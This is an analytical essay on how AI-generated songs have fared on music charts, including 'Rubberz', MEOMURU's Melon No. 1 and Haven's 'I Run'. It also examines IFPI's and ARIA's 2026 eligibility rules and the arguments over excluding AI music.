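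Haven's "I Run" has a better claim to being first. It apparently earned enough points for the Hot 100 in November 2025, but Billboard withheld it, according to the chart blog DJRobBlog. "Now and Then" reached the Top 10 two years earlier, but it was AI-assisted rather than AI-generated. Other AI-generated songs may have charted without being detected. Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" attracted suspicion because the voice was so unlike his own, and a more ordinary vocal might have gone unnoticed. "Rubberz" is therefore the first AI-generated song known to have made the Hot 100, and No. 58 is the highest known position for one.

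### A No. 1 in South Korea

An AI-generated song has done far better in South Korea. On 13 November 2026, "The Adult I Dreamed Of", by a project called MEOMURU, became the first AI-generated song to reach No. 1 on the Top 100 of Melon, the country's largest music streaming platform. It was still there a week later, ahead of new songs by K-pop groups such as ILLIT, according to The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026).

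The song came out in June and took five months to reach the top of a South Korean music chart. It is a rock ballad about how adulthood differs from what children imagine, and it spread as background music for short videos. By 20 November it had more than 22.9 million plays, and over half of its listeners were between 30 and 40, according to *力压当红K-Pop女团！AI歌曲首次登顶韩国音乐榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. That is an average of about a million plays a week, though most presumably came towards the end.

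Melon's chart is quite different from the Hot 100. It ranks songs on one service, in a country with less than a sixth of the US population, and a song doesn't need radio support. We can't infer much from the result about how MEOMURU would do in America. But it makes it hard to argue that listeners will never take an AI-generated song to the top of a major chart, which was still a reasonable view when the best example had a few thousand downloads.

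The public may no longer be able to tell AI music from human music, as the music critic Park Hee-a concluded from the No. 1, but the chart position isn't good evidence for it. MEOMURU's album description disclosed the AI vocals, so some listeners must have known and played the song anyway. Others probably heard it in a video and never read the description.

Reports differ on how much of the song is human-made. Two professional songwriters and producers run MEOMURU as part of a team called Glorywave. The Korea Times reported that they used Suno for the vocals and did the planning, songwriting and editing themselves. According to The Korea Daily's *AI music — '0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026), they wrote the lyrics and set the direction, while AI also produced the melody and arrangement. The song is about as AI-generated as Monet's if The Korea Daily is right, but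 less so if the pair composed the tune and used Suno only for the vocals.

The same uncertainty affects what the songwriters earn. South Korean copyright law protects only the human parts of a work, and the Korea Music Copyright Association, which collects songwriters' royalties, has no agreed way to identify those parts in an AI-assisted song. It set criteria in August 2026 and then withdrew them for further public discussion. As a result, the songwriters were receiving no royalties through the association in November, even for the lyrics they wrote themselves.

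## Which AI-made songs the charts accept

As of early December 2026, Billboard does not appear to have a written rule against AI-generated songs on the Hot 100. On 25 August it promised to identify and label AI songs on its charts but set no rule on which of them may chart, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*. There are no reports of a stricter policy since. Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) said the labels would help enforce Billboard's "existing rules" but did not name them. The only Billboard rule known to have kept an AI song off the Hot 100 concerns copyright disputes.

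In practice, Billboard has allowed AI songs on its charts. Several AI acts reached its specialist charts in 2025. According to VICE's *At least one AI-generated artist has appeared on the Billboard charts*, Billboard's staff confirmed the use of AI with a detection tool from the streaming service Deezer and published a list of the acts. "Rubberz" then reached No. 58 on the Hot 100, but Fenix Flexin was still denying that he had used AI, so the song is weak evidence of how Billboard would treat an openly AI-generated hit.

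Billboard may soon find such songs more easily. Luminate, which supplies its chart data, has built a program that flags songs likely to be AI-made and then checks them by matching their audio. Luminate started with heavily streamed songs from 2023 or later and planned to show its labels to customers by the end of 2026. It has not screened its whole database, so a song without a label may still be AI-made. It does not yet use streaming services' AI labels, and it has not said whether its own labels will affect a song's eligibility.

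### Haven's "I Run"

Billboard's one known refusal came in November 2025 and concerned "I Run", a dance track by the British act Haven that was released on 29 October and spread quickly on TikTok. The lead vocal sounds like a woman's, but Harrison Walker, who wrote the song, said it was his own voice, heavily altered. Some listeners suspected an imitation of the singer Jorja Smith, but Haven denied using Smith's voice as a reference, according to Complex. If Walker's account is right, the method was close to Ghostwriter's on "Heart on My Sleeve".

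DJRobBlog (2025) reported that a chart-data account with a good record expected the song to enter the Hot 100 in the low 60s, but it didn't appear. The blog first guessed that AI was the reason. On 20 November, Billboard said the reason was a legal dispute. It said it may withhold songs in active copyright disputes that could lead streaming services to delete them. The services had received dozens of takedown notices.

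Billboard's explanation is believable, since Xania Monet and Breaking Rust were on its other charts that month. But the dispute was about a software-altered voice, so AI was still part of the reason the song was excluded. Even if Billboard had included it, the song would have been about 50 places short of the Top 10.

Haven released a new version on 21 November, with vocals by the TikTok singer Kaitlin Aragon. It peaked at No. 9 in the United Kingdom and spent 24 weeks in the Top 100, according to Official Charts' *Chart history of I RUN*. By January 2026, "I Run" had passed 100 million streams worldwide and reached the top 10 of a Billboard electronic chart, according to a press release in Fresh Music Freaks' *David Guetta Drops Peak-Time Remix of HAVEN & Kaitlin Aragon's Viral Hit*. The dispute over the original continued, and Smith's label, FAMM, began seeking royalties in December, according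 to Wikipedia's *I Run*.

### The record industry's principles

On 29 July 2026, eleven record companies, including Universal, Sony and Warner, proposed that charts accept a song made with generative AI only if the AI tool is licensed, the track is "substantially human made", and nobody has inflated its streams. *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* (Houghton, 2026) lists the companies.

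IFPI, the recording industry's international trade body, adopted the principles a day later. The full text in IFPI (2026) adds three conditions. The recording must comply with the law, including copyright and personality rights, which can protect a person's voice. Its release must not break the AI service's terms. Listeners must be told about the AI where the law or an industry standard requires it. A chart compiler must leave a song out if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of the six conditions.

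IFPI applied the principles to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It is also working to extend them to 24 national charts, including those of Australia, Sweden, Germany and South Korea. Billboard and the UK's Official Charts are not on the list. Once Germany applies the principles, songs like "Verknallt in einen Talahon", which reached No. 48 on the country's official chart, should no longer qualify. The South Korean chart on the list is the Circle Chart, not the Melon chart that MEOMURU topped.

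IFPI did not define "substantially human made", and Mixmag MENA's *IFPI sets new principles for AI-generated music to qualify for official charts* noted that chart compilers may have to work out the details. An industry labelling standard from 10 July offers a starting point. Under that standard, Hypebot explained, a track counts as AI-generated if a model produced the lead vocal, a key instrumental part or the whole recording, and as AI-assisted if people performed it and a model contributed to some expressive element.

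The licensing condition gives the three big record companies a lot of influence. All three sued Suno and Udio in 2024, alleging that they trained their models on copyrighted recordings without permission. Warner has since settled with both and Universal with Udio, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). A song made with one of these programs might therefore fail the condition one year and a similar song meet it the next, because of a contract neither songwriter was involved in. The record companies' own songs also compete for the same chart places.

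### Australia's code

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), which publishes Australia's official charts, turned the principles into rules. ARIA (2026) announced on 25 August that wholly AI-generated tracks would be ineligible from the chart dated 31 August. In the new Charts Code, ARIA (2026) also excludes songs if AI generated "the primary portion of the creative elements".

According to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia's official charts*, ARIA's FAQ says that an AI-generated lead vocal or key instrumental part disqualifies a song. AI backing vocals behind a human lead, AI mastering, stem separation and AI drum machines are allowed. "Now and Then" would qualify, since software only isolated John Lennon's voice.

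Reports disagree about whether the AI tool must be licensed. *Australia bans AI-generated music* (McGuirk, 2026) said that eligible songs must come from legal AI services. Music Business Worldwide reported that ARIA had left out this requirement for now because licensing was changing quickly. The Code supports the second account, since it requires songs to comply with copyright law but has no separate test for the tool.

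ARIA's charts department decides first, and it can exclude a song it "reasonably" considers ineligible. It can ask the record company or distributor how the song was made and exclude the song if they don't help. A supplier who disagrees can take the case to a committee of senior executives from ARIA's member companies. Executives from the company that brings the dispute cannot take part in the committee's decision, but executives from rival companies can, even though their own songs might move up a place if the disputed song is excluded. The committee makes a recommendation to the ARIA board, whose decision is final. The process is confidential unless ARIA authorises disclosure.

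If a supplier makes a false declaration, ARIA can remove the song from past and future charts, adjust its positions, withdraw its sales certifications and ask for a No. 1 award back. The song also can't win an ARIA Award. The supplier must be honest and take reasonable care over the information it provides. If it breaches this duty, ARIA can suspend its requests to enter songs, and in serious or repeated cases can exclude it from the charts.

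These penalties only matter if someone discovers the AI. Catherine Strong, a sociologist of popular music at RMIT University, said that the system relies on self-reporting and that AI is getting harder to detect, according to Information Age's *ARIA bans AI-generated music from Australian charts*. The Queensland DJ Josh Fawaz's cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" led to the rule. It reached No. 2 on ARIA's chart of Australian singles in May 2026 and stayed in the top 20 for 16 weeks. Fawaz later changed the credits to disclose AI-generated vocals and drums. ARIA then told CBC News that the track did not meet the new requirements, "based on information provided by the artist".

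### Sweden and the United Kingdom

In January 2026, before IFPI published its principles, its Swedish branch barred "Jag vet, du är inte min", by an AI artist called Jacub, from the national chart, Sverigetopplistan, because the song was mainly AI-generated. The song's makers replied that human songwriters and producers had guided the creative process. The rule, however, concerned how much of the result came from a model.

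The UK's Official Charts Company seems to have no published rule specifically on AI. It excluded the original "I Run" under a policy against songs that may infringe copyright. The song had entered at No. 56 in early November 2025 and was at No. 9 in the next midweek update, according to Official Charts' *I RUN*. Songfacts' *I Run* reported that the company removed it before the final chart, citing takedown notices. The version with Aragon's voice later peaked at No. 9, so the company evidently did not object to the song itself.

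### Three songs under the new tests

None of these rules existed when "Heart on My Sleeve" came out, and the American chart still has no equivalent. Applying them to songs that the forecast's graders or later commentators treated as milestones shows how well they work.

| Song | "Substantially human made" under ARIA's rules | IFPI's conditions on tools and rights |
|---|---|---|
| "Heart on My Sleeve", original version | Unclear | Almost certainly fails |
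| "How Was I Supposed to Know?", Xania Monet | Fails | Doubtful, depends on Suno's licences |
| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin | Probably fails | Unclear, depends on Treblo's licences |

Ghostwriter wrote and sang "Heart on My Sleeve" before AI models changed his voice. ARIA bans AI-generated lead vocals, but its rule doesn't settle whether such a vocal counts as his performance or the model's. IFPI's rules would exclude the song much more clearly, because neither Drake nor The Weeknd had agreed to the imitation. YouTube had also received a valid complaint about a sample in the song, which would be a problem under both sets of rules. Disclosure makes little difference here, since listeners could hear whose voices the song imitated.

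Monet's song is the easiest to judge. Telisha Jones writes the lyrics, but Suno generates the lead vocal, so ARIA would exclude the song and IFPI's first condition would hardly matter. Her writing the lyrics wouldn't change this, because the labelling standard doesn't cover lyrics. Jones has been open about using Suno, and a chart compiler could also confirm it with a detector.

"Rubberz" fails if Treblo generated the lead vocal, as seems likely. It would also fail if Fenix Flexin sang over a Treblo-generated instrumental track, because ARIA treats a key instrumental part like a lead vocal. It might pass if his last account is true and AI was not used in the recording process. A chart compiler that relied on his word would have accepted the song for two months. Under IFPI's "reason to believe" standard, a compiler could have excluded it in late July, when Medasin published his evidence, and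 Treblo's detector would have strengthened the case a few days later.

### The dispute over excluding AI music

Supporters of exclusion want to protect human musicians. Every AI song on a chart takes a place from another song, and a charting place brings publicity and sometimes a record deal. Willie "Prophet" Stiggers, who heads the Black Music Action Coalition, said that AI artists should not be on the same charts as people and that their songs should carry a warning label, as explicit albums do. Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* agreed and suggested separate charts for AI music, at least for now.

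ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, also argued that a chart which rewards unlicensed AI output would undercut the recorded music that ARIA represents. This is a good argument for a licensing test, but ARIA has not adopted one. Its rule protects human performance much more than copyright. It excludes a fully AI-generated song even if every musician whose work was used in training was paid, and it can admit a human-led song that used an unlicensed tool.

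Fraud is a weaker reason to exclude AI songs as a group. Deezer says that up to 85% of streams on fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*. Compilers should discard fake streams, but they can do that for any song without excluding AI songs that have large real audiences.

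Romel Murphy, Monet's manager, called it gatekeeping when iHeartMedia, a large American radio company, decided not to play AI-generated music. He said 1.6 million fans were listening to Monet's song each week. Saving Country Music replied that those fans could still hear the song elsewhere and that a radio company may choose what it plays. That is a fair answer about radio, but it works less well for a chart, which is supposed to show what people chose.

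The purpose of ARIA's charts, according to its Code, is to accurately report music consumption in Australia. Fawaz's cover topped the national airplay chart for four weeks and drew more than 38 million Spotify streams, according to TechSpot's *AI music can no longer chart in Australia* (2026). Leaving out such a song makes a chart a less accurate record of what Australians heard.

The critic Peter A. Berry argued in *Billboard's AI music problem is obvious*, a May 2026 Miami Herald column, that charts have always been a competition between people as well as a record of popularity. He compared an AI act to a robot cyclist in the Tour de France and pointed out that a singer who uses Auto-Tune still sings. He also noted that Billboard has often excluded songs and sales from its charts. It removed Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road" from its country chart in 2019 and stopped counting albums sold in bundles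 with merchandise in 2020.

The bundle rule is a poor precedent for banning AI songs, because it was meant to measure demand for the music more accurately. ARIA, for example, tries to count four copies bought in one transaction as a single sale. A ban on AI songs removes music that people did want to hear. Billboard's removal of old hits is a closer parallel, since those songs are also still popular when they are removed, but such exclusions make the chart less complete. Labeling AI songs would keep the full record and tell listeners what they were hearing, so it seems a better fit for a chart meant to measure popularity. It wouldn't satisfy people who think unlicensed music should get no recognition.

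The rules also don't cover songwriting, an omission Steve Canfield criticizes in the Hypebot guest post. A song written by a model could therefore count as human-made if a person sings it, while Jones can't chart with her own words because Suno generated the vocals. Canfield thinks the rules leave out songwriting because nobody can tell from a chord progression or a verse who wrote it, whereas a generated performance leaves traces in the sound. Apple Music introduced a tag for disclosing AI-generated composition in March 2026, but it relies on people being honest.

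ARIA does require that "humans wrote the song", in the wording McGuirk quoted, and that they performed the lead vocal and primary instruments. But a false claim about authorship would be very hard to disprove. The North American songwriters' organisations ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN refuse to register fully AI-made works but accept partly AI-made ones, so a registration doesn't show how much a person wrote.

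### What a chart forecast measures under these rules

When a chart compiler can exclude AI-generated songs, anyone forecasting chart positions must also predict the compiler's rules. An openly AI-generated song can no longer enter the ARIA charts, however popular it is, so its absence there is no evidence about demand. A song could still get in if its maker hid the use of AI, but ARIA might later erase its position. A forecaster would need to say in advance whether a position still counts if the compiler later withdraws it.

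Billboard does not ban AI-generated songs, so one could still enter its US Top 10, but other companies' policies can affect whether one does. iHeartMedia's policy cuts radio play, which makes a high position harder to reach. Spotify said in August 2026 that it would label artist profiles built around AI-generated identities from mid-September and keep their music out of its recommendations by default. Spotify's policy can also affect forecasts based on streams, such as INFER's with its threshold of 10 million, which don't depend on chart compilers' rules.

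All these policies came after the forecast window closed in October 2024, so they can't explain why no AI-generated song is known to have reached the Top 10 in that window.
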